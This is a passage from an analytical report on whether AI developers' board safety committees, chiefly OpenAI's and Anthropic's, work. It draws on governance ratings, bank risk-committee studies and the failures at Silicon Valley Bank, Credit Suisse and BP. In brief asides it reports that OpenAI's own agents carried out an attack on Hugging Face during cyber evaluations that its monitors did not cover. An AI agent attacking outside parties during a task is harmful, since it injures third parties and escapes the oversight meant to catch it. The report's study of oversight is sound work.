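| 1 | Internal auditors who report to the safety committee and bring in outside specialists | Daily cooperation, and informal pressure on colleagues | No confirmed example for model safety |
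| 2 | Embedded evaluators who give the committee their complete findings | Access, and approval of the team | Transluce at OpenAI |
| 3 | Staff reports that go to directors unedited | The investigation, and how safe staff feel | SB 53 requires a channel in California |
| 4 | Embedded evaluators who report only to the public | Access, and often redactions | METR's planned reports at Anthropic |
| 5 | Outside reviewers of management's own risk report | The report and most of the evidence | Anthropic's policy |
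| 6 | Evaluators who work mainly for the company's researchers | Almost everything directors see | Goodfire at OpenAI |

Internal auditors rank first because they stay all year and can investigate whatever problems they find, while Transluce's team leaves after six weeks. This ranking assumes the committee can protect the auditors from pressure. If executives set the head of audit's pay, the team would rank near the bottom. Staff reports are hard to rank because one good report can be more useful than a year of audits, but directors cannot plan on getting one. A required audit could rank above all six if a law guaranteed the auditor's access and required the report to go straight to the committee.

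Building an audit team would take a developer months at least. In the meantime, the SSC could ask OpenAI to extend Transluce's delivery terms to Apollo, METR and Goodfire, and Anthropic's committee could ask METR and Accenture for the same. Neither change would give evaluators new access to models.

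## Judging whether a committee works

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should receive Transluce's complete findings about OpenAI's models, but the public may never learn what the directors do with them. Outsiders therefore have to judge a safety committee indirectly. Ratings of AI developers mostly cover the companies' promises. Banks have a longer record and enough risk committees to study statistically, and investigators have reconstructed what companies knew before several disasters.

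### Scores for published promises

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks, including their coverage of board oversight. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

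OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

These scores don't quite match the accompanying text. Stelling and colleagues write that such oversight exists at three companies, evidently those that scored above 10%, but also that one of them, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee. Anthropic earned partial credit because its full board approved changes to its policy and received test reports. So the frameworks described at most two committees, and Naver's is uncertain because its framework leaves final decisions to "the board (or the risk management committee)", which could mean a committee of executives.

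Anthropic did better than OpenAI on governance as a whole, despite its low score for a committee.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Committee that advises executives on risk | 90% | 10% | 90% (OpenAI) |
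| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42, an Abu Dhabi company) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 49% (Anthropic) |

OpenAI's 90% score is based on the passage that gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it require information from management. The committee can therefore demand test reports, but the passage does not require management to send them without being asked. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

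They also scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A score can also be too low, because a company may do more than it publishes.

Anthropic's 25% score is also out of date. It applies to a May 2025 version of the company's policy, well before Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee. The same method might still produce a low score today, since it counts only what is in the policy, and under version 3.4 Anthropic's papers go to the full board.

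### Newer ratings

The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published a newer rating in July 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, including governance and accountability. They used public data and information from the companies, though several companies did not answer the survey. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company earned an A in any category. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six categories, including governance.

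WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. A board committee might be expected to resist that, or at least to ask for reasons. But a governance grade combines many factors, so it is weak evidence about any one committee. The index came out on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators working from public data could not have known about the restart.

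*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics about a year after OpenAI's agreement with the two attorneys general, concludes that OpenAI has "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment met the agreement's terms, but objects that the two boards still overlap almost entirely.

They also raise a possible conflict of interest on the SSC. Citing material from Musk's lawsuit, they write that Adam D'Angelo, a long-standing member, personally held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. If he still holds them, he could gain when OpenAI uses more computing power. The size of his stake is unclear, and having one would not show that he has ever judged a model leniently.

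*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on the committee's resources. It says the memorandum with California requires OpenAI's nonprofit to staff the SSC properly, but the memorandum promises resources to the nonprofit as a whole and reserves none for the committee.

### What studies of banks found

Ratings would be more useful if companies with high scores went on to have fewer disasters. AI's history is too short to test this, but banking's is long enough. Many American banks set up board risk committees before the law required large banks to have them, so economists could compare banks that oversaw risk in different ways.

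In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied just over 70 large bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Part of the index measured the chief risk officer's standing, for example whether the officer was among the best-paid executives. The rest covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

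Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The timing makes it less likely that low risk produced the good score, but a cautious chief executive could have caused both. The index also combines the officer with the committee, so the results don't separate out the committee's contribution.

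*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks by whom their chief risk officer reported to. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

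Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly has the reporting line that the study linked to better results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises executives, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides alongside the chief executive. The finding comes from a single crisis, so it is suggestive at best, but it favours changing whom the safety officer answers to over adding another independent director.

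*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that setting up a risk committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. This does not necessarily mean the committees failed. In the paper's theory, a committee helps the board keep risk at the level that is best for shareholders, which may be higher than the bank's current level.

#### Why riskier banks may have more committees

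Stulz and colleagues also found that many large and complex banks had chosen to have a committee before the law required it. This makes simple comparisons between banks with and without committees misleading. Suppose that, without a committee, each of 50 risky banks has a 20% chance of failing and each of 50 safe banks has a 5% chance. A committee cuts a bank's chance of failure by a quarter. Risky banks see more need for a committee, so 40 of them have one, compared with 10 of the safe banks.

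| Group | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 banks with a committee (40 risky, 10 safe) | 6.4 | 13% |
| 50 banks without one (10 risky, 40 safe) | 4 | 8% |

In this invented example, banks with a committee fail more often even though every committee helps. If careful banks are more likely to form committees, the comparison can instead make committees look more effective than they are. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size and type of business, but not for everything its directors knew about its risks. The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers, because the companies with documented safety committees also build some of the most capable models.

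These studies use share returns and tail risk, which measure losses to stockholders rather than the outcomes a safety committee cares about. A committee could score well on both while its company imposed large risks on people outside it.

### Three companies where oversight failed

Investigations can show what information directors had, which averages can't. But investigators write with knowledge of the outcome, and they choose companies where something went wrong, so they seldom examine committees that quietly prevented a disaster.

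#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had reason to leave quickly. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of the failure that April. It found that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable for them. The measures the board had approved gave it only a limited view of the bank's weaknesses. But directors did have warnings. In May 2022, supervisors criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and the internal audit function. The bank had also broken its own long-term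 limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

The most useful finding for an AI committee is that in April 2022 the bank changed a risk model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. The change made its exposure to interest rates look smaller, although it still owned the same bonds. After failing tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals, the bank also relaxed the assumptions in those tests. A committee that received only the new results would have seen an improvement. A one-page list of what staff had changed since the last meeting would have prompted it to ask whether the risk had really fallen.

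The bank also had no chief risk officer, the person whose reports the bank rule relies on, for roughly eight months in 2022. Its risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's filing for stockholders. Frequent meetings improve a bank's score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but here the committee may have been meeting more in response to trouble.

The Federal Reserve was partly judging itself, which gave it a reason to stress the bank's mistakes, but it also blamed its own supervisors for acting too slowly.

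#### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when a client, the private investment firm Archegos, defaulted. Archegos had used contracts with several banks to make very large bets on the shares of a few companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for a special committee of Credit Suisse's board and published its report that July.

The committee in that story was a management committee that oversaw risky clients. Staff had warned that Archegos's potential losses far exceeded the bank's limit, in one instance by about ten times. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and wanted better protection for the bank, but did not discuss it again until 8 March 2021, less than three weeks before the default. By then the bank still had not obtained the stronger terms, and during March it paid out about $2.4 billion that Archegos was entitled to withdraw only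 because the old terms still applied.

The lawyers mostly criticized the business and its risk staff. Their account contains little evidence that the board's risk committee heard about this client in time to act. Even so, the committee's chair gave up his seat at the end of April under pressure from shareholders.

Directors can't review every client of a large bank, so they depend on a rule that decides which cases reach them. A breach of ten times the limit would be a sensible trigger. A promised fix that is still unfinished after six months would be another, because noticing a missed deadline takes no expertise. The OpenAI staff who allowed testing to continue in June 2026 also treated a warning as something to manage at their own level.

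The board had commissioned the investigation, so the lawyers reported to the people whose oversight was in question. The Swiss financial regulator later conducted its own proceedings and also severely criticized the bank's risk management.

#### BP

BP had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had already killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker had examined safety at BP's five American refineries.

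The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Injury figures mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls, and a plant can go years without an explosion while its equipment decays. The panel recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. BP did so, and the monitor reported on the refineries to the board's safety committee.

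Unlike most committees, this one therefore had an outside expert who reported to directors. But the monitor's job was to oversee the refineries, and Deepwater Horizon was an offshore rig that BP leased from another company, Transocean. The presidential commission on the spill found in 2011 that workers had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. Executives from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to mark seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later criticised the same focus on personal injuries that Baker's panel had found at the refineries.

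It isn't clear what BP's committee knew about this well, and a committee in London could hardly have read the pressure test. But it could have asked whether the panel's lesson applied to drilling. OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026, when its monitors did not cover the cyber evaluations. A safety committee should ask where the company has not yet applied a protection that works elsewhere. Boeing's directors might have asked the same question before Boeing had a safety committee.

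### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks, because banks have things that AI developers largely lack. Banks have decades of data on loans that went bad, so a committee can compare a forecast with what happened. Government examiners can enter a bank, read its files and order changes. Measures of capital and liquidity have legal definitions, though banks can still manipulate the assumptions behind them.

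A board committee overseeing catastrophic AI risk has little firm evidence to work from. No developer has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate future risk. Outside evaluators see only what their contracts allow and can't order a developer to stop. Developers choose many of their own tests, and reasonable ways of scoring the same test can give very different results.

These differences make the bank evidence more worrying, because Silicon Valley Bank's directors had settled measures and examiners with legal access and still did not act in time. The differences also mean that nobody can take a figure from banking and claim that a safety committee cuts the risk of an AI disaster by the same amount.

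It will be a very long time before researchers can study AI committees statistically. Suppose a developer without a committee has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and a committee halves that. Researchers would need about 200 company-years of data with a committee and 200 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If two companies had committees, collecting the first 200 would take about a century.

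AI safety committees have an advantage over bank boards because they can order another test of the same model, with more attempts or a different evaluator. A bank's directors can't rerun a financial crisis to see whether their controls work. A release is also a distinct decision with a date, so it is easier to tell afterwards whether the committee changed it.

Official investigations may provide better evidence sooner. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, and California was investigating the Hugging Face attack before it sued OpenAI in November. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release. If they can, they have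 a reason to find out what the committee saw. Any of these investigations could lead to a public account like the ones about Silicon Valley Bank and BP.

### OpenAI's first mission report

OpenAI could provide some of that account in the annual report on its mission that it promised California. That promise is stricter than Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations, which requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The statute therefore does not require Anthropic to report to the public each year. The Fletcher School describes public benefit corporations as owing an annual report to shareholders and the public, which is more than the statute requires.

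The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it or what, if anything, the company has reported about the SSC. No mission report was visible on OpenAI's news page on 10 November. That is weak evidence, since the company could have published the report elsewhere or later.

Before the due date, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover. Several would help outsiders judge the committee:

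- The contract language that defines which safety and security decisions need the SSC's approval, and the 2024 resolution that set out its authority.
- When and how the committee required safeguards or delayed a model, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.
- Cases in which directors who sit on both boards faced a conflict between their duties, and what they decided.
- Whether the committee's contractual rights will survive if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

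The Pentagon contract is a good test of the committee's scope because it involves no new model. An executive could treat it as an ordinary sale, while a director might see a decision about how a dangerous capability will be used. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything SSC members do and decide. This definition protects decisions the committee has already made, because the commercial board may then consider only the mission. It does not specify which contracts management should bring to the committee.

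A polished report could satisfy the memorandum without addressing any of this. Figures would be harder to evade. Even three would let readers compare this year's report with next year's: the number of releases the SSC reviewed, the number it delayed, and the size of its staff.

### Signs to look for

A company can easily give a committee outward features such as distinguished members, written terms and quarterly meetings. Silicon Valley Bank and BP had most of these. More useful signs that a committee works are hard to fake, or depend on events that someone outside management can confirm.

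The most informative sign that a committee works is that it has changed something executives wanted to do. A delay that management would have chosen anyway counts for little, so the reasons for delays matter as well as their number. The absence of delays proves nothing by itself, but if a company has had serious incidents and its committee has gone years without changing a safety test, a release condition or a release date, the committee probably isn't working.

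The failures above suggest other signs that a committee works. One is that directors hear when staff change a measure, as they needed to at Silicon Valley Bank. Another is that somebody checks that promised fixes were made, as somebody needed to at Credit Suisse. A third is that the committee's best source covers the right part of the business, which it did not at BP.

The members' own interests also matter. Members of OpenAI's SSC owe their duties to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the commercial company and will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. The concern is weaker because the money would go to charity and not to the directors, but people can be just as eager to raise money for a good cause.

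| Sign | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| It has changed a decision | Partly shown: its chair testified to two formal requests for delay, without details | Unknown |
| It receives evidence that management has not edited | Beginning: Transluce is to send its complete findings; unknown for the other three assessors | Unknown |
| It hears of serious trouble before the public does | Unknown for the weeks before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | Unknown |
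| It hears when staff change a test or a threshold | Partly: OpenAI promises to present material updates of its legal framework; unknown for tests | Unknown; staff criticisms of the Risk Report go to the full board |
| It follows repairs until they are finished | Unknown | Unknown |
| It oversees testing and internal use as well as releases | Partly: its scope includes development, but its express power to halt covers releases | Unknown |
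| Its members have relevant expertise | Yes: two of its five known members are AI researchers | Partly: experience in medicine, management and government, but no AI researcher |
| It has its own staff | No public evidence of any | Unknown |
| Its members gain nothing from a release | Doubtful: three sit on the commercial board, and critics report a member's stake in a supplier | Neither member is an employee; other ties unknown |
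| It accounts for its work in public | No published record of its decisions found | Its existence and members are public; no record of its work found |

Most entries in Anthropic's column are unknown because the committee only recently became public, and an unknown entry does not mean the committee fails that test. The company's share filing may give some details of the committee's scope and powers, and the committee's written terms would give more. If the committee has only just started work, no document could yet show whether it has changed any decisions. Outsiders could fairly ask again after it has reviewed two or three major models.

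OpenAI has less excuse for the unknowns, since its committee is more than two years old and a single table of past decisions would resolve several of them. The delays and Transluce's findings are real signs that the committee works, but it apparently lacks staff, which would leave directors dependent on management in a crisis.

Anthropic's committee may face a hard test early. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. If a future Claude model comes close to automating AI research, the committee's two directors would have to examine a danger that the company has also described as its business plan. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust might not be able to protect the committee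 in a dispute. A public explanation of what the directors asked for, and what changed as a result, would be better evidence of whether the committee works than any score for a written policy.
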